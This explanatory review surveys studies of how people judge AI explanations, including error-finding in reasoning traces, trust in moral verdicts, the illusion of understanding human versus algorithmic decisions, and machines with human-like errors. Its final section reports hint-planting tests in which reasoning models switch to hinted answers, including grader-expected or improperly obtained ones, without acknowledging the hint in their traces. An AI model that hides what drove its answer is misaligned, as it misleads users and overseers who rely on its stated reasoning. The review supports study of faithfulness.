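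Palod and colleagues recommend two-sided arguments for people who aren't confident that they can solve a problem. This fits the results on problems that participants thought they might solve given more time, where those who saw both sides were the most accurate. On problems that participants said they could not solve, they judged 46.7% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer, 56.7% with both sides and 58.9% with the trace. These groups are even smaller than the main ones, so the differences between the two kinds of explanation are weak evidence that either is better. Still, the results give some reason to think that a person can get useful evidence from a trace without being able to solve the problem.

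### Finding the step that went wrong

People may reject a wrong answer on a hunch, without finding an error in the reasoning. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested more directly whether people can find errors. They planted wrong calculations or false premises in the reasoning and asked people to identify the faulty step.

The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5 to solve problems in arithmetic, logic and factual question answering, and presented each solution in six formats. One was a direct answer, with no request for reasoning, and another was plain step-by-step reasoning. The *majority vote* format showed one of five attempts and how many of them agreed. Of the other three, one set out a plan before carrying it out, one split the problem into smaller questions, and one adapted a general template for problems of that type.

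The researchers recruited fifty participants through announcements in classes at their university. Each person worked on three problems, each shown in all six formats. For one problem they looked for errors, for another they rated their trust, and for the third they answered questions about how the reasoning fitted together.

| Format | Chose it as overall favourite | Planted errors located | False alarms on correct traces | Average willingness to rely on it (1–5) |
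|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% | 3.32 |
| Plain steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% | 4.04 |
| Majority vote | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% | 3.37 |
| Plan first | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% | 3.88 |
| Smaller questions | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% | 3.52 |
| Template | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% | 3.54 |

Participants were best at finding errors when they read plain steps. Lim and colleagues emphasise that people preferred more structured formats, but the preference was slight. The most popular format, which set out a plan first, got 13 votes, and plain steps got 11. When asked which format made errors easiest to detect, more participants chose plain steps than any other format, so they had some idea of what helped them.

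The gap between plain steps and plans in locating errors is large enough to take seriously. The false-alarm rates are less certain, since 7.7% and 19.2% would match 2 and 5 false alarms in 26 correct traces. The formats also weren't tested on quite the same mix of problems, because for factual questions the researchers planted errors only in the smaller-questions and template formats, where they could change a fact cleanly.

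Seeing six versions of a problem probably made errors easier to find. If the total is 42 in five versions and 45 in the sixth, the reader can spot the mistake by comparing them. Someone using a chatbot usually sees only one version, so the 95.5% success rate is unlikely to carry over to ordinary use.

An average trust rating can't show whether trust is calibrated, but Lim and colleagues count the high ratings for plain steps as another advantage of those steps, under the heading of trust calibration. Participants also gave these ratings on a different problem from the one with planted errors, so we can't compare their trust in sound and faulty traces.

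Participants also disagreed about which step led most directly to the answer. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, depending on the format, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. Two people can evidently read the same short trace and form different ideas of what the answer depended on. If so, they may also differ in their counterfactual simulations, which require predicting what would happen if one of the steps changed.

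### When readers already have a view of the answer

The exam problems were so hard that most participants had little idea of the right answer, but people often ask language models about matters they have opinions on. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied such a case, moral judgments. Each of 800 participants saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the AI's reasoning. For half of the cases, the researchers chose a verdict that contradicted the label in their dataset. A verdict counts as "right" here if it agrees with that label, which reflects a consensus among the people who labelled the data, and "wrong" if it does not.

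The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing a necessary step, introducing a contradiction or adding an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

| Reasoning | Reported an error, right verdict | Reported an error, wrong verdict | Trust, right verdict | Trust, wrong verdict |
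|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4% | 27% | 4.45 | 1.97 |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% | 3.72 | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 3.10 | 1.55 |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% | 3.02 | 1.43 |

Whether the verdict was right affected trust more than the quality of the reasoning did. People trusted the system more when it gave contradictory reasoning for a right verdict than when it gave intact reasoning for a wrong one. They were also much less likely to report a contradiction when the verdict was right. A reasoning trace is a less useful check on an answer if people examine it closely only when they already dislike the conclusion.

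Still, participants did respond to the reasoning, since a contradiction in it lowered average trust from 4.45 to 3.10 when the verdict was right. It was also reasonable for them to consider the verdict, because they were asked whether they would trust the system with similar cases. Someone who is confident that a conclusion is wrong has some reason to suspect an error in the argument for it, which may explain why 27% of people reported errors in intact reasoning that led to a wrong verdict.

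Trust fell mainly when people noticed a flaw. Participants who read flawed reasoning and reported an error gave an average trust rating of 1.99. Those who reported no error gave 3.12, close to the 3.23 average for intact reasoning. Park and colleagues don't treat this as proof that noticing an error lowered trust, because people who already distrusted the system may have been more likely to report one.

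Across both kinds of verdict, people noticed 39.4% of missing steps, compared with 69.0% of contradictions and 66.3% of invented details. This makes sense, because a reader can point to a contradiction but has to work out that a step is missing. Missing steps were also the most common fault when the researchers used GPT-5.2 to judge the unedited reasoning of six AI models. But Park and colleagues acknowledge that some of the missing steps may have been too obvious to state. A reader who fills in such a step correctly hasn't really been misled.

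Confident language also made people less likely to report errors. The researchers worded the reasoning confidently, with phrases such as "it is evident that", neutrally, or with hedges such as "possibly". People reported errors in 40.5% of cases with confident wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 50.4% with hedged wording. These averages are too low to cover only flawed reasoning, so part of the decline may reflect fewer false alarms. However, the effect was strongest for missing steps, which the researchers defined as flaws.

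Trust ratings hardly changed with the wording, but Steyvers and colleagues found that uncertainty language changed people's confidence in an answer. This may be because their participants had little else to judge the answer by, whereas people judging a moral verdict could compare it with their own opinion.

### Interactive displays

Reading a real trace can take much more effort than reading the ones in these error-finding experiments. The solutions in Lim and colleagues' study averaged fewer than four steps, while one small version of DeepSeek-R1 averages more than 15,000 tokens, or word fragments, on mathematical questions. If checking takes too much effort, people may skip it, as they did in the maze experiments.

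In *RETRACE*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) built a display that divides a long reasoning trace into phases, such as defining the problem, finding a first solution and checking it. A second language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, labels and summarises each phase. Readers can click a summary to see the original text. The researchers made two versions, one arranged as a timeline and the other as four expandable blocks.

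In a test of the displays, 18 people each read three traces, one as plain text, one as a timeline and one as blocks. They found the timeline significantly easier to use than plain text, and the blocks required significantly less mental effort. One participant compared the plain trace to "a book without chapters". Participants also summarized the model's strategy somewhat better with the displays, scoring a median of 1.5 out of 2, compared with 1 for plain text.

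The displays also gave people a much better idea of how much of the model's reasoning was checking. Two of the three traces were mostly checking (65% and 88% of the steps). People who read the plain text misjudged this share by a median of 14.6 percentage points, compared with 0.3 points for people who used either display. The displays showed the share directly, which makes this difference less impressive. But seeing the share led some participants to notice things they would otherwise have missed, including that the model had solved the problem well before it stopped checking.

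Participants reacted differently to this checking. Some had more doubts about the answer after seeing the model hesitate and repeat itself. Most of the others said that understanding the process made them more confident. The experiment can't show which reaction was better founded. Participants correctly judged whether the model's answer was right in 17 of 18 cases with plain text, 16 with the timeline and 17 with the blocks, so there was almost no room for improvement. Felder and colleagues attribute this to the questions, which were easy to check. One asked how many clips someone had sold in two months if she sold 48 in the first and half as many in the second.

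The summaries can also hide errors. Someone who reads only the top level of the display relies on Gemini's summary of a trace that DeepSeek-R1 wrote, and that summary can leave out the step where the reasoning goes wrong. Readers can open the original text, but they won't know where to look unless they already suspect a problem. A better test of these displays would use harder questions, include some wrong answers, and ask people to find errors in the reasoning. A method already exists in the error-finding task that Lim and colleagues adapted from work by Zhou and colleagues (2025) on interactive displays.

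## Does it matter whether a machine seems to reason as people do?

A reasoning trace reads like a person thinking aloud, and this may affect how people understand it. To work out what someone else is thinking, people often ask what they would think in the same position, which psychologists call *projection*. Someone who sees a friend hesitate over a menu may guess that the prices are too high, because high prices would make them hesitate. These guesses are quick and often right because people have a lot in common. But they rely on what the guesser knows about themselves, so they can miss other reasons, such as a nut allergy.

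Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) argue in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* that people who read an explanation of an AI's behaviour may imagine how they would have acted in its place, and may fill gaps in the explanation with their own assumptions. In the paper's main example, debris covers a self-driving car's camera, so the software misreads a 20 km/h speed limit sign and the car crashes after driving at 50 km/h. If the explanation mentioned only the speed, a reader might picture a driver in a hurry who ignored the sign, and would then expect the car to speed even with a clean camera.

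The wording of an explanation can encourage people to see a machine's reasoning as human-like. Jacovi and colleagues cite a study by Ehsan and colleagues (2021) in which both AI students and people without AI training attributed human-like thinking to AI systems after seeing their explanations. The effect was stronger when the explanations were in ordinary language, as a chatbot's usually are.

*Perceived parity* is the belief that a machine reaches its answers by the same kind of reasoning as a person. It might raise trust by making the machine seem familiar, or lower it by leading people to expect human prejudices. Either way, trust could change while the machine's accuracy stays the same.

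### Do people understand judges better than algorithms?

People often believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Someone may feel sure they know how a zip works, for instance, then find they can't say what the slider does to the teeth. Rozenblit and Keil named this the *illusion of explanatory depth* in 2002, and researchers have since found it for mechanical devices, natural phenomena and public policies.

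Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, asked whether people have the same illusion about how other people make decisions. They begin with the case of Eric Loomis, who was sentenced to six years after pleading guilty in 2013 to driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The sentence was based partly on an algorithm's assessment that he was likely to reoffend. Loomis appealed because the algorithm was proprietary and he couldn't find out how it had assessed him. Yet judges, recruiters and doctors often don't explain how they reach their decisions either, and people seem less troubled by that.

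In three experiments with about 400 people each, participants read about a decision made by either a person or an algorithm. They rated how well they understood the process, from 1 ("do not understand at all") to 7 ("completely understand"). Half rated it straight away, while the other half first had to explain the process in detail, writing "GAP" wherever they didn't know something.

| Decision | Person, rated straight away | Algorithm, rated straight away | Person, rated after explaining | Algorithm, rated after explaining |
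|---|---|---|---|---|
| A judge or algorithm assesses a defendant's risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| A recruiter or algorithm assesses a video interview | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| A radiologist or algorithm examines a scan | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

People who hadn't tried to explain anything rated their understanding of the judge 1.39 points higher than their understanding of the algorithm. Among those who had tried, the gap was 0.19 points. Explaining lowered the ratings for algorithms too, but by less, so people had overestimated their understanding of algorithms to a smaller degree. The gap shrank in all three experiments, though people who had tried to explain the recruiter's process still rated their understanding of it 0.8 points higher than their understanding of the algorithm's.

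Each of these averages comes from a different group of people, but this isn't a serious weakness because the researchers assigned the groups at random. The instruction to write "GAP" may have lowered ratings by prompting people to look for things they didn't know, but it was given to everyone who explained first, whether they had read about a person or an algorithm.

More importantly, the ratings measure only how well people *feel* they understand a process. Nobody scored the explanations or asked participants to predict a decision. Someone who can't describe how a judge weighs up a case may still be able to predict that the judge will refuse to release a man with twelve convictions. The experiments therefore show that people overestimate how well they understand the process, but not that judges are as hard to simulate as algorithms.

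### Is projection the cause?

Bonezzi and colleagues think people feel they understand a judge because they have some idea of how they would assess a defendant, and they project this onto the judge more readily than onto an algorithm. If so, changing people's confidence in their ability to assess defendants should change how well they think they understand the judge.

To test this, the researchers told some of 400 participants that assessing the risk of reoffending is rather easy and that ordinary people are good at it, and told the rest that it is very difficult and that ordinary people are bad at it. This time, the same participants rated their understanding of the judge or the algorithm before and after trying to explain it.

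| What participants read about the task | Judge, before explaining | Judge, after explaining | Algorithm, before explaining | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is easy | 4.64 | 3.26 | 3.96 | 3.23 |
| It is difficult | 3.76 | 3.29 | 3.99 | 3.08 |

Reading that the task was easy raised people's initial ratings of how well they understood the judge by almost a point, but barely changed their ratings for the algorithm. The difference for the judge disappeared after they tried to explain the process. Participants' ratings of how well they understood their own way of doing the task also correlated more strongly with their ratings for the judge (0.76) than with those for the algorithm (0.48).

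In another experiment, some participants first wrote about what made them different from a radiologist or from an algorithm. Their initial understanding of the radiologist averaged 3.25, compared with 4.17 for people who hadn't. The exercise had no significant effect on the illusion of understanding the algorithm, presumably because people already saw it as unlike themselves.

Both results fit projection, but each has another possible explanation. Judges are people, so someone who reads that people are bad at a task learns something about judges without projecting. And someone who lists how they differ from a radiologist will probably think of years of medical training, which reminds them of what they don't know. Together, the two experiments are still good evidence that projection plays some part. Bonezzi and colleagues don't claim that it is the only cause, since some of the illusion remained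 when they disrupted projection.

In a further experiment, about recruiters, they found that the illusion of understanding led people to trust human decisions more than algorithmic ones. They point out that projection could also have the opposite effect. People who know they tend to favour others like themselves may expect a recruiter to do the same, and so prefer the algorithm. If projection works this way, making a machine seem more human won't always make people trust it more.

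### Explaining a skin cancer app

Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, found a similar illusion in medicine. Across five preregistered experiments with 2,699 people, participants overestimated how well they understood doctors' decisions. They also believed they understood doctors' decisions better than those made by algorithms, which made them more reluctant to use an algorithm.

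A brief explanation reduced this reluctance. In one version, a diagram showed that the algorithm compares a photograph of a mole with a library of moles known to be benign or cancerous. If the mole looks more like the cancerous ones, the algorithm classifies it as "high risk". Other participants saw an equivalent explanation of how a doctor examines a mole.

In one of the two experiments that tested explanations, explaining the algorithm raised people's willingness to use it from 4.61 to 5.31 on a seven-point scale, almost exactly matching their willingness to use a doctor whose process was also explained (5.32). In the other, willingness to use the algorithm rose from 4.66 to 5.49 but stayed below the figure for the doctor, 6.07. Explaining the doctor's process didn't make people less willing to use the doctor.

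The researchers then ran Google search ads for a real skin cancer app. One ad said only that the algorithm checks whether moles are cancerous. The other added that it compares their shape, size and colour with those of cancerous moles. Across 14,013 showings, people clicked on the second ad 6.4% of the time and on the first 3.3%. This suggests that the effect extends beyond surveys, though a click shows interest in an app, not reliance on its diagnosis.

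Neither the diagram nor the advertisement gave any information about how often the algorithm was right. A much worse app that also compared moles with a library could use exactly the same words, and people would presumably be just as keen to try it. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues would therefore call the added trust unwarranted. It could still do some good, because a person who avoids an accurate app for lack of a diagram is underusing it. But these explanations raised willingness to use the app in general, and a patient would need different information to know which of its diagnoses to doubt. (The feeling of understanding may itself be partly an illusion, since the diagram doesn't show how the algorithm measures similarity.)

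### Predicting an AI by consulting oneself

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, turned projection into a mathematical theory of how people interpret explanations. The theory proposes that people expect an AI to decide as they would themselves if they see no explanation. When they do see one, it proposes that they compare it with the explanation they would have given for each possible answer, and favour the answer whose explanation matches best.

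The theory concerns image heatmaps, also known as *saliency maps*. Suppose a person sees a picture, *x*, and a saliency map, *e*, and wants to know whether the AI's answer was *c*. The theory uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

P(*c* | *e*, *x*) = *p*(*e* | *c*, *x*) × P(*c* | *x*) ÷ Σ [*p*(*e* | *c*′, *x*) × P(*c*′ | *x*)]

P(*c* | *x*) is the *prior*, how likely the person thought the answer *c* was before seeing the map. P(*c* | *e*, *x*) is the *posterior*, how likely they think it is afterwards. The sum in the second half runs over all the possible answers, *c*′, and makes the posteriors add up to 1. The remaining term, *p*(*e* | *c*, *x*), is the *likelihood*. Here it measures how plausible it is that the person would have drawn this map to justify the answer *c*:

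*p*(*e* | *c*, *x*) = λ × exp[−λ × (1 − *s*)]

In this formula, *s* is the similarity between the AI's map and the person's own map for that answer. It is 1 when both maps highlight the same places in the same proportions, and 0 when they don't overlap. The decay rate, λ, sets how quickly the likelihood falls as the maps become less similar. The exponential shape comes from a law proposed by the psychologist Roger Shepard, which describes how people generalise from one thing to another that resembles it.

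In one picture from the study, people without a map leaned towards thinking the AI had answered "toaster", but it had answered "quill". Here is how the theory would explain a change of mind, using invented numbers and a decay rate of 3.

| | Toaster | Quill |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Similarity between the AI's map and the person's own | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| exp[−3 × (1 − similarity)] | 0.091 | 0.549 |
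| Prior × the row above | 0.064 | 0.165 |
| Posterior | 0.28 | 0.72 |

The posterior for "toaster" is 0.064 ÷ (0.064 + 0.165), or about 0.28. The λ at the front of the likelihood cancels because it is the same for both answers. The person first thought "toaster" was more than twice as likely as "quill". But the map is about six times as likely if the answer is "quill", because it highlights roughly where they would look for one, so they change their mind. With a decay rate of 1, the same map would change their belief less, and they would still slightly favour "toaster", at 0.56.

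The prior comes from the person's own view of the picture, and the likelihood compares the AI's map with the person's own, so nothing in these formulas describes how the AI works. A map will therefore help people predict an AI that looks for quills where they would. But if the AI had arrived at "toaster" by attending to the feathery part of the picture, even a perfectly faithful map would push people towards the wrong prediction.

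### Testing the theory on 89 pictures

Yang and colleagues tested the theory with 89 pictures and an image classifier, ResNet-50. For each picture, participants chose which of two labels they thought the classifier had given. One label was always correct, and the other was either the classifier's actual mistake or a label it was likely to confuse with the correct one. In the final analysis, 41 participants had seen only the pictures and 46 had also seen saliency maps. Other people marked the regions they considered important for each label, and the researchers used these markings as the human maps in their formula.

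Participants without saliency maps predicted that the classifier would be right 73% of the time. It was right on only 30 of the 89 pictures (34%), because the researchers had deliberately included many that it got wrong. Yang and colleagues take the 73% as a sign of projection, since people find such pictures easy and would expect the AI to find them easy too. But people would make the same predictions if they believed that AI is good at recognising pictures. Testing pictures that people know they often misjudge, such as optical illusions, might help to distinguish the two explanations.

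The maps made people's predictions about 14 percentage points more accurate on pictures the classifier got wrong, and about 3 points less accurate on pictures it got right. We would expect this if people compared the maps with where they would look themselves. When a classifier makes a mistake, it has often attended to something odd, and the map shows this. But a classifier can also attend to something odd and still be right, and then the map makes people doubt a correct answer. On 33 of the 89 pictures, people's predictions were worse with the map than without it.

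The average gain across all the pictures was 8 points, but this depends heavily on the classifier's large share of mistakes. If the two effects stayed the same, they would cancel out for a classifier with about 82% accuracy. With a more accurate one, the maps would make people's predictions slightly worse overall. That threshold is a rough estimate, because the 3-point loss is small and uncertain, but Xie and colleagues' sub-questions had the same problem.

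The theory predicted people's responses to each picture well, with a correlation of 0.86, although Yang and colleagues hadn't preregistered this test. Some of that success must come from the prior, which they measured by asking other people about the same pictures. A stricter, preregistered test compared the full theory with a version that ignored the maps. The full theory was significantly better at predicting responses to pictures that the researchers had held back when they chose λ. The comparison between maps therefore helps explain people's responses, but the correlation alone doesn't show how much.

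Yang and colleagues' theory that people project onto an AI is in some tension with the experiments on judges, where Bonezzi and colleagues found that telling people a task was easy hardly changed how well they thought they understood an algorithm. The difference may come from the tasks. People can recognise a toaster themselves, so their own answer is an obvious starting point for predicting a classifier's, but most have never assessed a defendant's risk of reoffending and may imagine that an algorithm does it with statistics they would never use.

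### Machines that make human mistakes

If people expect machines to decide as they do, a machine that makes human mistakes should seem more trustworthy than one that makes strange ones. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, tested this without giving people any explanations.

They first asked 305 people to judge 50 cases in one of three tasks: whether a defendant would reoffend, whether someone in a photograph was over 21, or whether a person on a speed date wanted to see their date again. This showed which cases people found hard. They then built simulated machines that were equally accurate but made different errors. One kind was wrong only on cases that most people got wrong, another was wrong only on cases that most people got right, and a third was wrong at random.

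Another 596 people each worked with one machine. For every case, they gave an answer, saw the machine's advice and then gave a final answer. After each of the first 25 cases, they found out whether they and the machine had been right, so that they could learn what errors it made. On the remaining 25, they got no feedback, but gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

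People rated the machine with human-like errors as more useful, accurate and predictable than the one with errors unlike people's. The two machines were in fact equally accurate. The human-like one probably was more predictable, although the researchers didn't ask anyone to predict the advice. A person who always assumed that the machine would agree with them would have been right 74% of the time with the human-like machine and only 43% with the other.

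The first two rows of the next table come from the participants' answers. The last two are estimates from the researchers' statistical model and cover only cases where the person and the machine disagreed at first.

| | Human-like errors | Random errors | Unhuman errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine agreed with the person's first answer | 74% | 56% | 43% |
| The person switched when the machine disagreed | 43% | 31% | 26% |
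| The person switched when the machine was right | 47% | 37% | 36% |
| The person switched when the machine was wrong | 34% | 21% | 12% |

When the machine disagreed with them, people were much more likely to follow it if it made human-like errors, but their trust was no better calibrated. They accepted more of the advice that would have corrected their mistakes, but also nearly three times as much of the advice that replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

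Grgić-Hlača and colleagues write that they found no evidence that varying a machine's similarity to humans might help people tell good advice from bad. Their own model suggests otherwise for the machine whose errors were unlike people's. People were 24 percentage points more likely to follow its advice when it was right than when it was wrong, compared with 16 points for the machine with random errors, a statistically significant difference. The figure for the machine with human-like errors was about 13 points.

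People probably judged better with the machine whose errors were unlike their own because those errors were easier to catch. Such a machine goes wrong on easy cases, where people have good grounds to overrule it, while a machine with human-like errors goes wrong on hard cases, where people miss the mistake because they would make it themselves. Their better judgment therefore doesn't mean that they understood the machine better.

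The machine a person agrees with most easily may also be the one they learn least from. Suppose a person and two machines each answer seven of ten questions correctly. The first machine gives the same three wrong answers as the person, so it can never correct their mistakes. The second gets those three questions right but misses three that the person knows. With the second machine's advice, the person would score ten if they took only the correct advice and four if they took only the wrong advice.

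In the experiment, people trusted the humanlike machine more, but their final accuracy was slightly higher with the unhuman one, a difference that was only borderline significant. The unhuman machine also changed more of their answers overall because it disagreed with them more often, even though they were less likely to accept its advice when it did. They still missed many of its corrections.

This experiment varied the pattern of the machines' errors, not the reasoning behind them. The researchers didn't tell participants how any of the machines worked or ask whether they thought a machine reasoned as they did. Participants may have trusted the machine with humanlike errors more because they thought it reasoned as they did, or they may have trusted the unhuman machine less because they found its mistakes on easy cases more serious.

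### Explanations modelled on human perception

Some researchers have instead tried to make explanations more human. In *Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process*, Zhang and Lim (2021) designed a system that recognises emotions in speech and explains its answers in a way that resembles human perception. According to the psychological account they use, people first pick out the important parts of what they see or hear, then organise them into recognisable cues and compare these with remembered or imagined examples.

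The system explained each stage. A heatmap marked the most important moments in a voice clip. Written cues compared the clip with another emotion in everyday terms, such as louder, shriller or slower. Other clips let people hear the same actor say the same words with a different emotion. Zhang and Lim had hoped to generate these comparison clips with AI, but a classifier recognised the intended emotion in only 30.7% of the generated clips, so they used real recordings for the experiments with people.

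In the main experiment, the researchers asked 175 people to listen to clips and say which of eight emotions the actor was portraying. They left 14 people out of the analysis because they hadn't played any of the clips. Participants saw one of four combinations of explanations, or none, and the system's answer stayed hidden during the main test.

| Explanation | Effect on choosing the right emotion, compared with no explanation |
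|---|---|
| Heatmap | No significant improvement |
| Comparison clips | Improvement, but not significant by the researchers' strict standard |
| Comparison clips and written cues | Significant improvement |
| All three | No significant improvement |

Adding the heatmap to the most successful combination seems to have removed the benefit. The study didn't establish why, but an explanation for every stage of human perception may be too much to take in while listening to a three-second clip. In Anderson and colleagues' strategy game, too, people who saw two kinds of explanation made the worst predictions at some decisions.

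People may have learned more about emotions than about the system from the successful combination. One participant described narrowing down the possible emotions, listening to the clips for those and choosing the closest match. This would work just as well with recordings that had nothing to do with AI. Because Zhang and Lim used only clips that the system had labelled correctly, a participant could predict the system's answers perfectly by recognising the emotions, without learning anything about how it worked.

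The experiment can't show whether relatable explanations reduce overreliance, because there was no wrong answer for people to reject. Zhang and Lim argue that an AI should "think" in a human-like way to earn people's trust, but their results support a more modest claim, that familiar examples and everyday words can help people with a perceptual task.

### From classifiers to chatbots

These experiments used simple algorithms and classifiers, not conversations with language models. Projection seems even more likely with a chatbot, because its replies can include phrases a person would use, such as "I think" or "wait, that's wrong". GPT-4's answers about pork in Casablanca show how this could mislead, since a reader would assume a general rule that the model didn't apply to the next question.

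Projection might also explain why participants in Palod and colleagues' study found one-sided arguments more helpful than real traces. A tidy argument may look more like the reasoning people imagine they would use.

However, tidy arguments are also easier to read, and the study didn't test whether people thought the machine reasoned as they do. A more direct test would follow Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' design, keeping a chatbot's accuracy the same while changing how human its reasoning sounds, and measure whether people accept more right answers, more wrong ones or both. Readers may also misjudge which steps in a reasoning trace affected the answer.

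### Is it a double standard to demand more of machines?

If people understand human decisions less well than they think, it may be unfair to complain that machines are opaque. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, lays out the argument as two premises and a conclusion:

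1. Opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If they are, then the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken.
3. So that concern is mistaken.

This is Hill's reconstruction, which is blunter than the original. Zerilli and colleagues call transparency and explainability important, and aim their criticism at some proposals for regulating AI.

The first premise rests on evidence that people don't know why they make their own decisions. In an experiment by Johansson and colleagues, participants saw two photographs of faces and chose the more attractive one. The researchers then secretly swapped the photographs and asked participants to justify their choice. Most didn't notice the swap, and sincerely gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. If a judge can invent reasons in the same way, those reasons may be no more faithful than the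 explanations a method such as LIME produces for a classifier.

Bonezzi and colleagues' experiments show that outsiders know less about a judge's decisions than they think. The experiments are sometimes relevant here, but they don't establish this premise, because they don't show how much the judge knows or how much a good lawyer could find out by asking.

A philosophical reply to the first premise starts from the idea of *mindshaping*. When people give a reason for what they did, they also commit themselves to acting on it in future. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience. If she then hires someone with even less experience, her colleagues will accuse her of inconsistency. To avoid this, she may start giving experience the weight she claimed to give it. Even if her explanation was inaccurate at first, it then becomes a better guide to her decisions.

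There is some evidence that this happens. In follow-up experiments on the swapped photographs, people who had defended a face they hadn't chosen tended to choose it when they saw the pair again. Strandberg and colleagues found something similar with political attitudes. They misled participants about how they had answered a policy question, and many accepted the false answer and argued for it. The change in attitude was still visible a week later, especially among people who had given reasons.

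A judge who explains a decision by the defendant's age is under some pressure to decide the next case by age. An explanation produced by a separate program has no such effect on the system it explains. Suppose a system for predicting reoffending relies on ethnicity, but the explaining program names age because the two are correlated in the records. Age will predict many of the system's outputs, but not all. The explanation will remain wrong until a programmer corrects it, because the explaining program can't make the system use age.

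This reply shows only that people can sometimes be more transparent than machines, not that they generally are. That refutes the first premise if the premise covers every decision, but not if it is a claim about the average. The reply also depends on someone checking. A recruiter's colleagues can catch her being inconsistent only if they see her other decisions, and a biased recruiter may be able to find a respectable reason each time. Regulating her future decisions also does little for the applicant she has already rejected. The experiments with swapped photographs illustrate this, because people's later choices matched the reasons they gave even though those reasons had played no part in the original choice.

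Language models that write out their reasoning before answering partly resemble both sides of this comparison. The text a model has written becomes part of the input for the rest of its answer, so its stated reasons can affect that answer, unlike reasons given by a separate explaining program. But this influence normally ends with the conversation. The recruiter's commitment carries over to her next interview, whereas telling one user that experience matters most doesn't commit a model to telling the next user the same.

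The second premise can be challenged even if people and machines are equally opaque. We could demand better explanations from both. There may also be good reasons to treat them differently. If every court in a country uses the same software, one hidden error affects all of them, while judges with different prejudices don't all make the same mistake. Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a double standard in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, arguing that two kinds of situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people.

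Such a standard has a drawback, though. Bonezzi and colleagues warn that society could lose out by rejecting accurate but opaque algorithms in favour of less accurate people whom we only think we understand. How much transparency to demand of an algorithm therefore depends partly on how well it performs compared with the person it would replace. For a defendant such as Loomis, knowing how often the judge's and the algorithm's past predictions came true would be more useful than knowing which seems to reason more like he does.

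## Is the reasoning people read the reasoning that produced the answer?

A person can follow every step of a reasoning trace, reach the model's answer and still be wrong about why the model gave it. Suppose someone asks a model which of four metals conducts heat best, and adds that a professor favours aluminium. The model writes that metals conduct heat through their free electrons, that aluminium has plenty of these, and that the answer must be aluminium. A reader who follows this argument reaches the same answer. But if the model answers "copper" whenever the question doesn't mention the professor, the remark changed the answer, even though it does not appear in the trace.

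This reader succeeded at forward simulation but would fail at counterfactual simulation, because they would also expect the model to answer "aluminium" without the remark. Researchers still often treat traces as explanations. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that, of 1,000 papers from the previous year that used chains of thought, 244 also regarded them as a way to make models interpretable.

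### Planting a hint

The most common test of whether a trace is faithful works like the example with the professor:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

Turpin and colleagues published an early test of this in 2023, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes how they biased models by, for example, attributing an answer to an authority or giving worked examples whose correct answers followed a pattern in their position. The models' answers shifted, but their explanations didn't mention the cause. An online essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, explains that if the question affected the answer only through the written reasoning, similar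 reasoning should lead to similar answers. A hint that changes the answer without appearing in the reasoning must therefore have affected it in some other way.

Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. According to Young, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The unfaithful traces were longer than the faithful ones, so a reader couldn't treat length as a sign that a trace was complete. When Anthropic's training led models to exploit hints more often, the models mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

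Young then ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models whose trained parameters are public (*open-weight* models). The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with hints that always pointed to a wrong option. In 10,276 cases a model switched to that option, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the trace as acknowledging reliance on the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and also varied a lot with the kind of hint. Larger models did not reliably have higher rates.

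| Hint | Traces that acknowledged relying on it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A tag attached to the question gives this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

These percentages depend heavily on how the researcher runs the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have been updated and that his judge may have been more lenient. When he scored a second way, by searching for telltale words and then asking a panel of models about the unclear cases, the overall rate was 82.6% instead of 69.7%.

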